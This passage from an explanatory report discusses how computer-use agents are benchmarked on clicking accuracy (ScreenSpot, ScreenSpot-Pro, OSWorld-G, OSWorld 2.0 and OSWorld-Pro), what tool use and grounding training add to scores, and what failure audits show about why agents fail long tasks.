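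This method fails if the first guess is far from the target. For the instruction "delete file or folder", OS-Atlas-7B first pointed to a code editor in the background, so the crop left out the file window where the button was. The team's second method, ScreenSeekeR, addresses this by having GPT-4o suggest regions likely to contain the target and elements likely to be near it, such as a "new" button beside "delete". OS-Atlas-7B locates these, and the program searches the most promising regions first, cropping further as it goes. Once a region is small enough, OS-Atlas-7B picks a target and GPT-4o checks it.

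ScreenSeekeR, which combines GPT-4o with another model, reached 48.1%. GPT-4o could hardly find anything on these screens by itself, but it could infer from how software is usually laid out where the other model should search. Most of the remaining errors were on icons. ScreenSeekeR found 22.4% of them, compared with 64.1% of text elements.

### What a Python tool changes

OpenAI reported ScreenSpot-Pro scores when it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists 86.3% for the new model and 64.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 got about 350 more items right, a difference far too large to be chance, and made more than 60% fewer errors.

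Both models had a Python tool that let them write and run short programs while working on an answer. A model can use such programs to crop a screenshot, enlarge part of it and look again, much as the ScreenSpot-Pro team's methods did. OpenAI said scores are "much lower" without the tool, but gave no figures. Anthropic's version includes standard image-processing libraries and a separate cropping function, according to *Section 6*, part of an online summary of the company's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model.

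Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released that May, reports scores of 82.3% without tools and 87.9% with Python. The model's predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored 79.5% and 87.6%. Anthropic averaged each score over five runs at the highest effort setting, so the gap between each model's two scores is a fairly clean measure of what Python adds.

The table lists these results with others from launches, in percent. The with-tools scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, another part of the same online summary. The lower Opus 4.6 score comes from a comparison by All Things How, a technology site, and was apparently measured without tools. The last three rows come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of September 2026.

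| Model | Developer | Without tools | With Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | – | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | – | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 69.0 | 83.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | – | 92.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 79.5 | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 87.3 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 76.9 | – |
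| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 92.7 | – |

Tools added about 14 points for Opus 4.6, 8 for Opus 4.7 and 6 for Opus 4.8. The benefit probably shrank because newer models locate small targets better without tools, leaving fewer errors for tools to fix. Tools can also hide differences between models. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 by 2.8 points without them but by only 0.3 points, or about five items, with them.

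A ranking that ignored tool use would be misleading. GPT-5.2 scored 86.3% with a Python tool and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% without one, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the newer model is worse. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra both scored just under 93%, but Astra did so without tools.

A score without tools is a better measure of how well a model sees, but a score with tools may be closer to how an agent performs in use. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, includes zooming among the available actions, along with clicking and typing. However, each extra look takes time and computation, and click accuracy doesn't measure speed.

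### How much room is left

The best score on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools rose from 18.9% in January 2025 to 92.7% in September 2026, set by GPT-6 Astra. The model missed about 115 items. Some of those may be mislabeled, as some items were in the original ScreenSpot, so the highest achievable score is probably below 100%.

The test is nearly saturated but can still separate some strong models. Astra leads Fable 5 by 5.4 points, or about 85 items, which is roughly five times the standard error. This lead is much less likely to be due to chance than Nova Act's lead over Claude in 2025, because both the gap and the test are larger. The comparison is still imperfect because OpenAI reported the highest score each model got at any effort setting, and the Fable 5 figure comes from Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

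Fable 5 was also no longer Anthropic's newest model when Astra launched. Fortune (2026) reported on the launch on September 3, two days after Anthropic published its report on Fable 5.1. OpenAI listed no ScreenSpot-Pro score for Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 or Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so its table shows only that Astra beat one rival model.

Anthropic had by then stopped featuring ScreenSpot-Pro. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers four other tests of vision and computer use, including OSWorld 2.0, in which agents complete long tasks on a working computer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has the same four tests. Anthropic described the new selection as drawn from realistic tasks that reflect how professionals use its models, and did not give saturation as the reason for the change.

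OpenAI kept ScreenSpot-Pro in its results table for Astra but based its case for the model's computer-use ability on OSWorld 2.0, where it could report a higher score and less time per task. Fortune reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters Astra could fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed". ScreenSpot-Pro cannot support that claim because it tests single clicks on still images.

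## Experiments on whether better clicking makes better agents

Cheng and colleagues, who made ScreenSpot, expected that a model that clicks more accurately would also complete more tasks. They wrote that advances in grounding "directly correlate" with better performance by agents. To test this, they trained SeeClick and its base model, Qwen-VL, on the same agent tasks. Only SeeClick had the earlier grounding training.

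The experiments used three benchmarks. MiniWob has about 100 kinds of small web task on simplified pages, and the model must finish the task. Android in the Wild (AITW) contains recordings of people using phones, and Mind2Web contains recordings of people using real websites. The model sees each recorded screen and predicts the next action, so these two scores count correct steps, not finished tasks. The table gives results in percent, and the Mind2Web figures are averages over its three test sets.

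| Measure | Qwen-VL | SeeClick |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWob, tasks completed (35 task types) | 48.4 | 67.0 |
| AITW, correct actions | 54.3 | 59.3 |
| AITW, correct clicks | 57.4 | 66.4 |
| Mind2Web, correct steps | 11.5 | 20.9 |
| Mind2Web, correct element | 14.4 | 24.3 |
| Mind2Web, correct operation (F1 score) | 84.8 | 84.1 |

SeeClick did better on all three benchmarks. On Mind2Web, the two models were about equally good at choosing the operation, such as clicking or typing, but SeeClick found the right element far more often, which may explain its overall advantage. On MiniWob, its advantage was clearest in tasks where the layout changes between attempts, so a model cannot succeed by memorising where a button was.

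The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of grounding. SeeClick's extra training included reading text at a given location and summarising phone screens, and either skill could help an agent. SeeClick was also well behind the best agents that read a page's HTML. One of them got 52.0% of steps right on Mind2Web tasks from familiar websites, against SeeClick's 25.5%.

Cheng and colleagues also plotted the scores of several checkpoints, versions of SeeClick saved at different points in its training. Scores on all three agent benchmarks rose with the ScreenSpot score. But these were a few checkpoints of a single model, and any two skills that improve with training will rise together, whether or not one causes the other.

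### Replacing only the coordinates

Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with OS-Atlas. They built an agent from GPT-4o, which planned each task and chose every action, and tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a working computer. They then replaced the coordinates GPT-4o gave for its clicks with coordinates from a grounding model. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original ScreenSpot, weighted by item, and the percentage of OSWorld tasks completed.

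| Source of coordinates | ScreenSpot | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o itself | – | 5.0 |
| SeeClick | 55.7 | 9.2 |
| OS-Atlas-Base-4B | 70.1 | 11.7 |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 82.5 | 14.6 |
| People, for comparison | – | 72.4 |

Because GPT-4o did the planning throughout, this is good evidence that better coordinates cause an agent to finish more tasks. The three grounding models also rank in the same order on both tests. OS-Atlas-Base-7B completed 54 tasks and SeeClick 34, a difference of slightly more than two standard errors. The nine-task gap between SeeClick and the smaller OS-Atlas could easily be due to chance.

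OS-Atlas may have done better partly because the test environment was familiar. Its developers collected their Linux training screens in OSWorld's own environment, while SeeClick had no desktop training data. OS-Atlas's lead over SeeClick might therefore be smaller on other desktops.

Even with the best coordinates, the agent failed 315 of the 369 tasks. The swap closed only about a seventh of the gap between GPT-4o and people. OS-Atlas was far from perfect, so some of the remaining failures were surely still missed clicks, and the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4o would do if every click landed in the right place.

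The results by application suggest that inaccurate clicking wasn't the main obstacle in more complicated tasks. In the email program Thunderbird, the agent went from completing none of the 15 tasks to completing 4, while people completed 7. For the 101 tasks that span several applications, the percentages are consistent with the agent completing 8 with SeeClick and 9 with OS-Atlas-Base-7B, while people completed 74.

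### Harder instructions and more training data

By May 2025, the best models scored about 90% on ScreenSpot-V2, yet agents failed most OSWorld tasks. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, argued that this gap was partly due to the test. They said ScreenSpot's short, clear references to single elements leave out the knowledge of software, understanding of layout and fine control that an agent needs. They also criticized ScreenSpot-Pro for using very high resolutions, which they considered rare in ordinary use.

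Their alternative, OSWorld-G, has 564 instructions for screenshots from earlier agents' runs on OSWorld. It scores clicks as ScreenSpot does, but many of the targets are harder. One instruction is to place the cursor between a word and the number after it. Another is to close the top notification bar when several similar close buttons are visible. In 54 cases the target is missing and the model should refuse, for example when the instruction is to open Firefox but the screen has no Firefox icon.

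OS-Atlas-7B scored 27.7% on OSWorld-G, compared with about 84% on ScreenSpot-V2. UI-TARS-7B scored 47.5%, compared with 91.6%. Most of the models tested never refused correctly.

Models struggled partly because they lacked knowledge about software. Xie and colleagues rewrote every instruction so that a person with little computer experience could follow it. For instance, "Open the filter function" became a request to click the button with a funnel icon beside the search settings. Models generally did better on the rewritten instructions, just as some do better with a planner's help.

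The team also created Jedi, a collection of 4 million training examples. They gathered icons from code repositories and extracted others from installed programs. Language models wrote interface code for controls such as sliders, and the team rendered it as images with known coordinates. They took whole layouts from design templates and real screenshots. The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL models on Jedi, earlier datasets and 2.6 million examples of impossible instructions.

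Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ScreenSpot-V2 score by only 2.9 points, from 88.8% to 91.7%, but raised its OSWorld-G score by 22.7 points, from 31.4% to 54.1%. The ScreenSpot-V2 score had little room left to rise. Despite the millions of training examples, the model hardly improved at refusals, getting only 4 of 54 right.

To measure the effect on whole tasks, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write an instruction for each step and Jedi carry it out. This raised success on OSWorld from 5% for GPT-4o alone to 27%. Part of the increase came from allowing more steps, since the agent completed 22.7% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 27.0% with a limit of 100. A fairer comparison is with Aguvis-72B, a larger grounding model, which completed 17.0% with the same planner and a 15-step limit. That is 5.7 points below Jedi, or about 21 fewer tasks.

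As with OS-Atlas, some of the gain may come from familiarity, because Jedi's training data included screenshots from agents' runs on OSWorld. Comparing Jedi's two sizes also suggests that small improvements in grounding don't always make a better agent. The 7-billion-parameter model beat the 3-billion one by about three points on each of ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G, but by only 0.3 points on OSWorld, which is within the variation between runs.

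### What makes agents fail

Clicking in the wrong place was a leading cause of failure for the computer-operating agent described in *Agent S* (2024). In a review of its failed tasks from a subset of OSWorld, these grounding errors occurred in 53% of the tasks and planning errors in 35%, with some tasks containing both.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, found a different pattern. It examined 150 runs that five benchmarks, including OSWorld, had scored as failures. In 16 of them the agent had succeeded, in 7 the task was broken, and 5 were unclear. For each of the other 122, the reviewers identified the earliest error that caused the run to fail.

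| Cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking results and responding to feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning or misreading the task | 43 | 35.2% |
| Carrying out actions | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% |

Only 9 of the 17 failures in carrying out actions were grounding errors, such as clicking the wrong control. The most common single problem, found in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same.

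The count of nine probably understates the role of missed clicks. A click that misses often does nothing, and if the agent then repeats it, a reviewer could blame either the aim or the failure to notice the miss. The two AI models that labelled all the runs agreed only moderately on causes, although people reviewed every case where they disagreed. The audit also covers different agents and tasks from *Agent S* and assigns one cause per run, so comparing the two sets of percentages gives only a rough idea of any trend.

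*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another method to examine what happens within runs. It divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, most of which depend on earlier subgoals. An AI judge reads the whole run and decides which steps made progress and which subgoals the agent completed. The judge's final verdicts matched human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, almost as often as a second human reviewer's did.

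On OSWorld-Pro, a task counts as complete only if the agent achieves every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The older Opus 4.8 had the best score on OSWorld-Pro, 77.7%. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are also longer and involve more applications, so the stricter checking of the agent's process is not the only reason for the lower scores.

The table compares the share of clicks that made progress with the share of tasks completed, in percent.

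| Model | Clicks that made progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 72.4 | 55.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0 | 28.9 |

Progress per click differs from click accuracy, since an agent can hit the button it aimed for and gain nothing. Still, MiniMax M3 often missed basic targets, such as the "x" when it tried to close a window. The Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely made such mistakes.

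Models with similar click results varied widely in how many tasks they completed. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B were within two points of each other on clicks, but Luna completed more than twice as many tasks as Qwen. Every model made progress less often when dragging or moving the pointer, which ScreenSpot doesn't test, than when clicking. For Opus 4.7, 41.0% of drags and pointer moves made progress, compared with 86.3% of clicks.

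### Tasks that take hours

Agents have largely mastered the original OSWorld. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a revised edition, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top system at 90.2%. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on the speed of computer-use agents, notes that several developers report above-human scores.

OSWorld's tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. The 108 tasks in its successor, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must prepare an expense claim from receipts, bank records and an old report, and respond to an email that arrives while it works.

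At the benchmark's release in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its partial score was 54.8%, meaning it passed a little over half of the checkpoints in an average task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, charts the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint.

Scores have risen since. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion and 77.9% partial. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run, so a better model may not explain all of the increase over Opus 4.8. The same leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% partial, but on a subset of tasks that work offline.

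Most of the failures in June had little to do with where the agents clicked. Agents forgot requirements, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They also completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes.

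One kind of failure did involve clicking, but ScreenSpot could not have detected it. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving, though a person can close it easily. The agent correctly locates the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

### How click errors add up

Small error rates do more harm in longer tasks, which was part of Amazon's argument for testing single actions. If misses are independent and the agent cannot recover from them, its chance of finishing a task of n clicks is pⁿ, where p is its click accuracy.

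If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its misses, each click ends well with probability p + (1 − p)r, and the chance of finishing is

(p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to tasks of 30 and 90 clicks. The 90-click case is a rough estimate for OSWorld 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.7 made about 318 tool calls per task and clicks were 27% of all the agents' actions.

| Click accuracy | Misses repaired | Finishes 30 clicks | Finishes 90 clicks |
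|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 21% | 1% |
| 95% | Half | 47% | 10% |
| 95% | Nine in ten | 86% | 64% |
| 99% | None | 74% | 40% |
| 99% | Half | 86% | 64% |
| 99% | Nine in ten | 97% | 91% |

An agent that misses one click in twenty but repairs most of its misses finishes more tasks than one that misses one in a hundred and never notices. MiniMax M3 completed 28.9% of OSWorld-Pro's tasks even though only 39% of its clicks made progress. If each subgoal had needed one click and any failure had ended the task, it would have finished a nine-subgoal task about once in 4,800 attempts. It recovered by trying again, but this took time. It used 21 steps per completed subgoal, compared with 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

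The formula leaves out several things. Misses are not independent, because an agent that fails to recognise an icon once will probably fail again. Some misses cannot be undone, such as a click on "send" instead of "save". Agents can also avoid many clicks by using keyboard shortcuts or writing code. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software.

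Agents could still do much more to repair their mistakes. In the *OSWorld 2.0* analysis, recovery and repair made up less than 7% of every model's effort. The problem extends beyond computer use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence of the error before they failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.
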